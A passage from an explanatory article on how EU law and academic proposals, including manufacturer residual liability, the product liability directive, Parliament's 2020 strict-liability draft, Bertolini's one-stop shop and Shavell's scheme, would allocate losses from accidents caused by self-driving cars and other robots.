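| **Supervisor careless, car defective** | Nothing | €100,000 |
| **Supervisor careless, car not defective** | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Pedestrian careless, car defective** | Nothing | €100,000, less if the court reduces it, or nothing |

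The third row follows from Article 13 of the directive, under which a third party's part in causing the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The supervisor is a third party to the pedestrian's claim against the carmaker. In the earlier case, where the supervisor has only €20,000, MRL alone leaves the pedestrian €80,000 short. If the car was defective, the directive entitles the pedestrian to the full amount from the carmaker, which may then be able to recover some of it from the supervisor under national law.

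Guerra and colleagues would keep ordinary product liability for malfunctions, so the contrast with the directive is smaller in practice. If a software bug contributed to the crash, the pedestrian could sue the carmaker even though the supervisor was careless. But if the car's only failing was a design limitation, the supervisor's negligence would relieve the carmaker of all liability under MRL. Under the directive, a court could decide that the limitation was a defect and order the carmaker to pay.

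The directive is also stricter than MRL on manufacturers that rely on warnings. Under Recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and the use a manufacturer must expect includes foreseeable lapses of concentration by people using machinery. A car that is safe only if its supervisor always pays attention could therefore be defective.

MRL goes further than the directive in the second row, where the car is not defective. It would also cover losses that the directive excludes, such as damage to a van that a plumber uses only for work.

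### Strict liability or negligence?

How often the situation in the second row arises will depend on how courts interpret "defect". Miriam Buiten, a scholar of law and economics, argued in 2024 that the defect requirement places product liability somewhere between strict liability and negligence. It works much like strict liability if courts find defects readily, and more like negligence if claimants struggle to prove them.

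To illustrate this argument with the earlier research example, suppose that courts treat a car as defective whenever its manufacturer has spent less than a certain amount on research. Real courts would look at the car's safety instead, but in the model research spending determines safety. As before, a manufacturer that spends r on research faces expected accident losses of 100/r. If it pays for every accident, it does best by spending 10, for a total cost of 20.

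| Research needed to avoid a defect | What the manufacturer spends on research | Expected loss paid by manufacturer | Expected loss left to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 25 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the manufacturer does just enough to avoid liability, as it would under a negligence rule. In the last row, it is cheaper to sell a "defective" car and pay for the accidents, so the rule works like strict liability.

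A research standard of 10 leads to the same amount of research as manufacturer residual liability (MRL), but only if the court knows that 10 is the right amount, which Guerra and her co-authors doubt. Under the standard, victims also bear the remaining loss. The manufacturer has no liability to pass on, so operators pay no usage fee and use their robots too much.

Buiten wrote that Guerra's work and similar papers had shown the drawbacks of strict liability and negligence for robot accidents but had not explored the concept of defect. She had reservations about the EU's test for defects, because the public may trust AI too much or too little. She also noted that a product's capacity to learn could be used to argue for more liability or for less. She was writing about the Commission's proposal, and recital 32 of the final directive favours more liability.

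Guerra and colleagues had answered part of this criticism in advance. They wrote that MRL "is not a rule of products liability", because it applies whether or not the product was defective. Their model therefore does not need a definition of defect.

It does not show how much MRL would add to existing law. Guerra and her co-authors assume that design limitations are not defects, and Parisi repeated in 2023 that they cannot be grounds for product liability. The directive will already cover much of what MRL was meant to cover if European courts treat most harmful responses to unforeseen situations as defects, but MRL would add a great deal if they read the term narrowly. How useful the proposal would be in the EU therefore depends largely on the question that Buiten found missing from the paper.

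Buiten also disagrees about who should pay. She argues that liability should depend on who controls an AI system, and that the manufacturer and user should share liability when neither has full control. A user who does not have to monitor a highly autonomous system still chooses whether to use it. MRL relies on the usage fee to influence that choice, so her argument for sharing liability is strongest where manufacturers cannot charge one.

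If MRL counts as a product liability rule, EU law could also prevent a member state from adopting it. Article 3 of the directive bars member states from setting stricter rules than the directive's own on the matters it covers, but Article 2 still allows national claims based on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. A country that wanted MRL could argue that the ban does not apply because MRL does not depend on a defect. If the EU's Court of Justice instead treated MRL as a stricter form of product liability, the country could not introduce it without a change in EU law.

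## Strict liability and insurance as alternatives, and who has cited the proposal

The EU could make whoever runs a high-risk robot strictly liable for the harm it causes and require them to carry insurance. The pedestrian on the slippery road could then get compensation without anyone deciding whether the car was defective or the supervisor careless. The European Parliament asked for such a law in 2020, and a study written for Parliament in 2025 recommended a stricter version.

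### Parliament's 2020 draft

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a resolution with a draft regulation attached. Parliament reports that it passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Members compared the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car, because both control a risk to other people. They also thought the operator would often be the first person a victim could identify. A victim such as a pedestrian usually has no contract with the operator and may find it hard to prove fault.

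The draft uses "operator" in a wider sense that includes both frontend and backend operators. A frontend operator benefits from the system's operation and has some control over the risk. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. The draft includes backend operators only where product liability law does not already cover them. If there are several operators, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the operators then divide that amount according to how much control each had.

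Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, summarises the draft's rules for high-risk systems, which the Commission would list in an annex:

- The operator is liable even if they took due care or the system acted autonomously. Force majeure, meaning an overwhelming outside event, is a defence.
- The operator must have insurance up to the limits on compensation.
- Compensation is limited to €2 million for death or injury. The limit is €1 million for property damage, or for serious immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss.

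For other AI systems, the draft presumes that the operator was at fault. Operators can rebut this by showing, for example, that they chose a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates.

If self-driving cars are on the high-risk list and the supervisor owns the car, the supervisor is a frontend operator and owes the pedestrian €100,000, however carefully they watched the road. Their insurer pays. A defence of force majeure would probably fail, because a slick road is an ordinary hazard of driving. Under MRL, the carmaker would pay instead.

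The limits apply to each accident, however many victims there are. If the car skidded into a bus queue and injured ten people, each with losses of €300,000, they would share €2 million and receive €200,000 each.

### One party to sue

Andrea Bertolini, a private law scholar, wrote the 2025 study at the request of Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Bertolini supports strict liability but thinks Parliament's draft left victims with too many possible defendants. He gives the example of a driver with AI-controlled prosthetic arms who leaves the road and hits an obstacle. The driver may have made a mistake, the prosthesis may have misread a nerve signal, or someone may have maintained it badly. If the driver was entirely to blame, a claimant who sues the maintenance company recovers nothing. Making every operator liable regardless of the cause would solve this, but each would have to insure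 against the same accident.

Bertolini proposes a "one-stop shop", in which a single party that controls the system and benefits from it pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from others along the supply chain. To match the AI Act, he would prefer to divide this role between the provider, who markets the system under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. Which of them pays would depend on who was using the system, and in what setting, when the harm occurred.

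He would not limit compensation. He argues that a limit of €2 million could be far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless car that injures several people. Force majeure would remain a defence, and lawmakers could consider another for cases where the victim was totally reckless.

If a taxi company runs the car on the slippery road, the company owes the pedestrian €100,000. If the supervisor is a private owner, there is no deployer, because the AI Act's definition excludes personal use. The pedestrian would then presumably claim from the carmaker as provider, which is also the result under MRL.

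Bertolini expects a business that has paid for many similar accidents to be better than an injured individual at finding the cause. The business could negotiate with its supplier, switch to a safer one, or combine its losses into one product liability claim. But that claim would still require a defect, so if a court decided that the car's failure to detect the slick road was not one, the taxi company would bear the €100,000 loss unless its contract with the carmaker provided otherwise.

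Guerra and colleagues doubted that operators could put much pressure on manufacturers, because an algorithm's safety is hard to judge. This is a good objection to relying on private owners, but a weaker one for a company with hundreds of cars, which could compare the accident records of different models and refuse to buy the worse ones.

Bertolini compared four options for the AILD, whose withdrawal was not yet final. He ranked strict liability first, a new fault-based rule for high-risk systems second, withdrawing the AILD third, and passing it unchanged last. He ranked passing it unchanged below withdrawal because he thought a weak directive would get in the way of a better one.

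In an earlier study for the same committee, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, Philipp Hacker was more open to combining fault-based and strict liability. He criticised the Commission for cutting short its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability, and recommended replacing the AILD with a regulation on liability for software generally. Parliament's research service published the study on 19 September 2024, as Agence Europe reported in *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*.

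### Paying the state instead of the victim

Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considered a future in which most vehicles drive themselves. Rules about driver fault would then do little to prevent accidents, because travellers would no longer be driving. In his model, strict liability for manufacturers would also tend to leave accident risks the same as with no liability. Shavell proposed a form of strict liability in which damages go to the state, and argued that it would reduce risks more than conventional rules and be easy to administer.

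Shavell identified the problem in 1980 that a liability rule can only divide a loss between the parties. Paying the state avoids this problem. If two driverless cars collide and cause €100,000 in harm, the state can collect the full €100,000 for each car.

Guerra and colleagues object that the scheme leaves victims uncompensated. If a driverless car broke the pedestrian's leg, the state would receive €100,000 and the pedestrian nothing. They also point out that victims who cannot recover their losses have no reason to sue, so the rule might go unenforced.

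The lack of lawsuits matters more for some robots than for others. Police often attend serious road accidents, and the car's records could help the state bring a claim. But if a household robot breaks someone's wrist, the state may never find out unless the victim has a reason to report it.

Under Shavell's scheme, pedestrians bear their own losses, so they have a reason to walk less near traffic. Careful pedestrians lack that reason under MRL, and these objections do not address this advantage. The better incentive depends on leaving victims uncompensated. The state could compensate them with the money it collects, but this would bring back some of the incentive to walk too much.

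### When nobody supervises the car

Guerra and colleagues leave fully autonomous robots out of their model, but MRL could be applied to them too. If a self-driving car with no supervisor hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian would bear the loss if careless, and the carmaker would pay otherwise. MRL would then amount to strict liability for manufacturers, with a defence if the victim was negligent.

Bertolini's rule would often lead to the same result. A careful pedestrian would receive €100,000 from the carmaker if it was the provider, or from the taxi company if one was running the car. A pedestrian who stepped into the road while reading a text message would probably get nothing under MRL but might still be paid under Bertolini's rule, since he would consider an exemption only for total recklessness.

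Agreement between these two proposals does not show that the rule would reduce accidents. The rule is close to one that made no difference to risk in Shavell's model, but in the model Guerra and colleagues used, liability leads manufacturers to spend more on research.

### Should a court ask whether the supervisor was careful?

The proposals differ more when a person supervises the car. The table shows who would pay the pedestrian first, before any attempt to recover the money from someone else:

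| | Supervisor careful | Supervisor careless |
|---|---|---|
| **MRL** | Carmaker | Supervisor |
| **2020 draft, supervisor owns the car** | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| **Bertolini, taxi company's car** | Taxi company | Taxi company |
| **Bertolini, privately used car** | Carmaker | Carmaker |

Only MRL requires a court to decide whether the supervisor was careful. Bertolini wants to avoid such disputes because humans and machines increasingly share tasks, which makes it expensive to work out what went wrong. Even switching on the self-driving function could be a mistake, depending on the weather and traffic. In the slippery road example, the carmaker could argue that a careful supervisor would have driven manually on such a cold night.

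His evidence comes from product liability. A 2018 evaluation for the Commission found only 798 court cases in 25 member states between about 2000 and 2016, and claimants won no more than 60% of the cases under the old directive. Bertolini attributes this mainly to the difficulty of proving a defect and its link to the harm. These figures are less relevant to MRL, under which nobody has to prove a defect, and they leave out settlements. Courts also have far more experience judging whether a driver was careless than whether an algorithm was defective.

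If the person who controls a risk always pays for the harm, that person has a reason to be careful even when the court does not examine fault. In *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, Langlais and Li (2025) model robots that people sometimes drive themselves and study different combinations of liability rules. Their 2024 draft shows that users take the right amount of care under both strict liability and negligence, as drivers do in Shavell's 1980 model.

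This result supports the 2020 draft and Bertolini's rule for the taxi company, which can train and discipline its supervisors. It does not hold for the private car in the last row. If the carmaker pays even when the supervisor was asleep, the supervisor has no financial reason to stay awake, unless the carmaker can recover the money from them. Recovering it would require a second case about the supervisor's negligence, so a court would still have to examine fault.

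### Does liability make manufacturers invest in safety?

MRL depends on manufacturers spending more on safety when they have to pay for accidents. Bertolini says product liability has no measurable effect of this kind. In his view, reputation and safety regulation lead manufacturers to invest in safety, because lawsuits are slow and their outcomes uncertain, while customers and investors react to bad news at once. He cites the fall in Boeing's share price after the second 737 MAX crash.

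Bertolini's main empirical example is American light aircraft. He says that lawsuits threatened to destroy the industry, so Congress exempted manufacturers from product liability, and that twenty years later the number of accidents had not changed. But the law, the General Aviation Revitalization Act, protects manufacturers only once an aircraft is 18 years old, so they still had to worry about lawsuits over new designs. Comparing accident numbers also does not show what would have happened without the law, and Bertolini notes that strict safety regulation remained in force.

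He also compares the United States, where claimants bring tens of thousands of product liability cases a year, with Europe, where there are very few. European products do not seem to be much more dangerous, so he concludes that litigation does not explain safety. However, many manufacturers sell similar products in both markets, so the threat of American lawsuits may make products safer in Europe too.

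This evidence gives reason to doubt that MRL would work as intended, but it is not a test of the rule, because a manufacturer could not escape MRL by disputing a defect. Bertolini's own proposal also relies partly on incentives. He expects insurance costs to be reflected in prices and make safer products more competitive, which is close to how MRL is supposed to work.

Langlais and Li use a theoretical model in which a manufacturer with no competitors invests in making its robots more autonomous. When conditions suit the autonomous mode, the robot drives itself, and the manufacturer can reduce accidents through maintenance. Otherwise the user drives. Product liability applies to the manufacturer when the robot drives, and tort law applies to the user when the user drives. Each can be based on strict liability or negligence, which gives four combinations.

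Maintenance and care are at the right level under all four combinations, but the manufacturer may sell too many or too few robots and spend too much or too little on research. In the 2025 version, the combination that leads to the most output and autonomy depends on the size of the market, and strict liability for both the manufacturer and the users "never dominates".

A simpler example with made-up numbers shows why market power matters. Suppose a monopolist can sell Q thousand robots at a price of 10 − Q, and each robot costs 2 to make. Under strict liability the monopolist also pays for the expected harm, while under negligence it avoids liability by taking due care, and victims bear the harm.

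| Expected harm per robot | Best output for society | Monopoly output under strict liability | Monopoly output under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Monopolists sell too little in order to keep prices high, and strict liability reduces sales further. In this example, negligence therefore brings output closer to the best level when the expected harm is small, but leads to far too many robots when it is large.

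Langlais and Li do not test MRL. In their model, the manufacturer never pays for accidents that happen while a careful person is driving, and its research makes robots more autonomous, not safer in a given mode. But their results are a reason for caution about applying MRL outside the competitive markets that Guerra and colleagues assume. In the 2024 draft, Langlais and Li conclude that even strict liability for everyone would lead to the right investment only if a regulator also controlled output and the manufacturer could charge each buyer the most they were willing to pay.

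### What insurance can fix

Insurance solves the problem of careless supervisors who cannot pay damages, which MRL leaves open. Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, argues that this "judgment-proof problem" could undermine both deterrence and compensation for harm from AI. People with few assets can lose only what they have, so they take too little care.

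Suppose closer supervision would cost the supervisor €500 a year in time and effort, and would reduce the annual chance of a €100,000 accident by one percentage point. It is worth doing because it prevents €1,000 in expected losses each year. But a supervisor who has only €20,000 can lose no more than that, so closer supervision saves them just €200 a year and they do not do it.

Compulsory insurance would pay the pedestrian in full, including the €80,000 that this supervisor could not afford. Its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can tell which supervisors are attentive. If it can and charges them €1,000 less, supervisors have a good reason to be attentive. Otherwise, everyone pays the same premium, and the supervisor loses even the €200 incentive.

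Kovac, drawing on Shavell's work, notes that insurance can still discourage people from doing a risky activity too much, even where poor monitoring makes them less careful. For example, an insurer that charges by the mile makes each trip more expensive, much like the usage fee under MRL. Robots that record how people use them should make both mileage and attentiveness easier to monitor. Kovac nevertheless concludes that lawmakers should rely mainly on safety regulation before accidents happen.

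Insuring manufacturers raises a similar difficulty. An insurer can charge more for a model that often crashes, but a new model has no accident record, and the insurer may be no better than a court at judging whether the manufacturer did enough research. Until accident data are available, careful and careless manufacturers may pay similar premiums.

Lawmakers could combine compulsory insurance with MRL. Insurance for operators would protect victims when a negligent operator couldn't pay, and insurance for manufacturers would cover old robots whose makers had gone bankrupt. Courts would still have to decide who was negligent to determine which insurer paid, but the victim would be compensated either way.

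### Who has cited the proposal

The two papers have modest citation counts. The University of Bologna's record for the paper in which Guerra and colleagues set out MRL listed 13 citations in Scopus and 10 in Web of Science on 3 January 2026. Its record for the companion paper, *Liability for robots I* by Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2022), listed 10 in Scopus and 14 in Web of Science on 26 April 2026. The databases overlap, so adding their figures would count many works twice. EconPapers, an economics index, listed only two citations of the companion paper in March 2025.

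The clearest examples of work building on MRL are by its own authors. In 2023, Parisi extended the rule to third parties such as swimming pool operators, and Guerra and colleagues restated MRL in the 2024 handbook chapter.

Outside researchers have discussed the proposal without using its model. Miriam Buiten's 2024 article criticises it for leaving out the concept of defect. Langlais and Li cite both papers in the introduction to their 2024 draft, the first as part of the legal debate and the second in a review of economic models. Their own model has no rule of residual liability.

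Bertolini does not cite Guerra, Parisi and Pi in his discussion of whether product liability improves safety, his case for strict liability, or his policy options, where their work would be most relevant. They had cited several of his earlier works in 2021. The official summary of Hacker's study does not mention them or MRL, but the full study may cite them. It is also unclear whether the European Commission cited them in its impact assessment for the AILD, published ten months after their papers appeared online. The Commission did not propose their rule.
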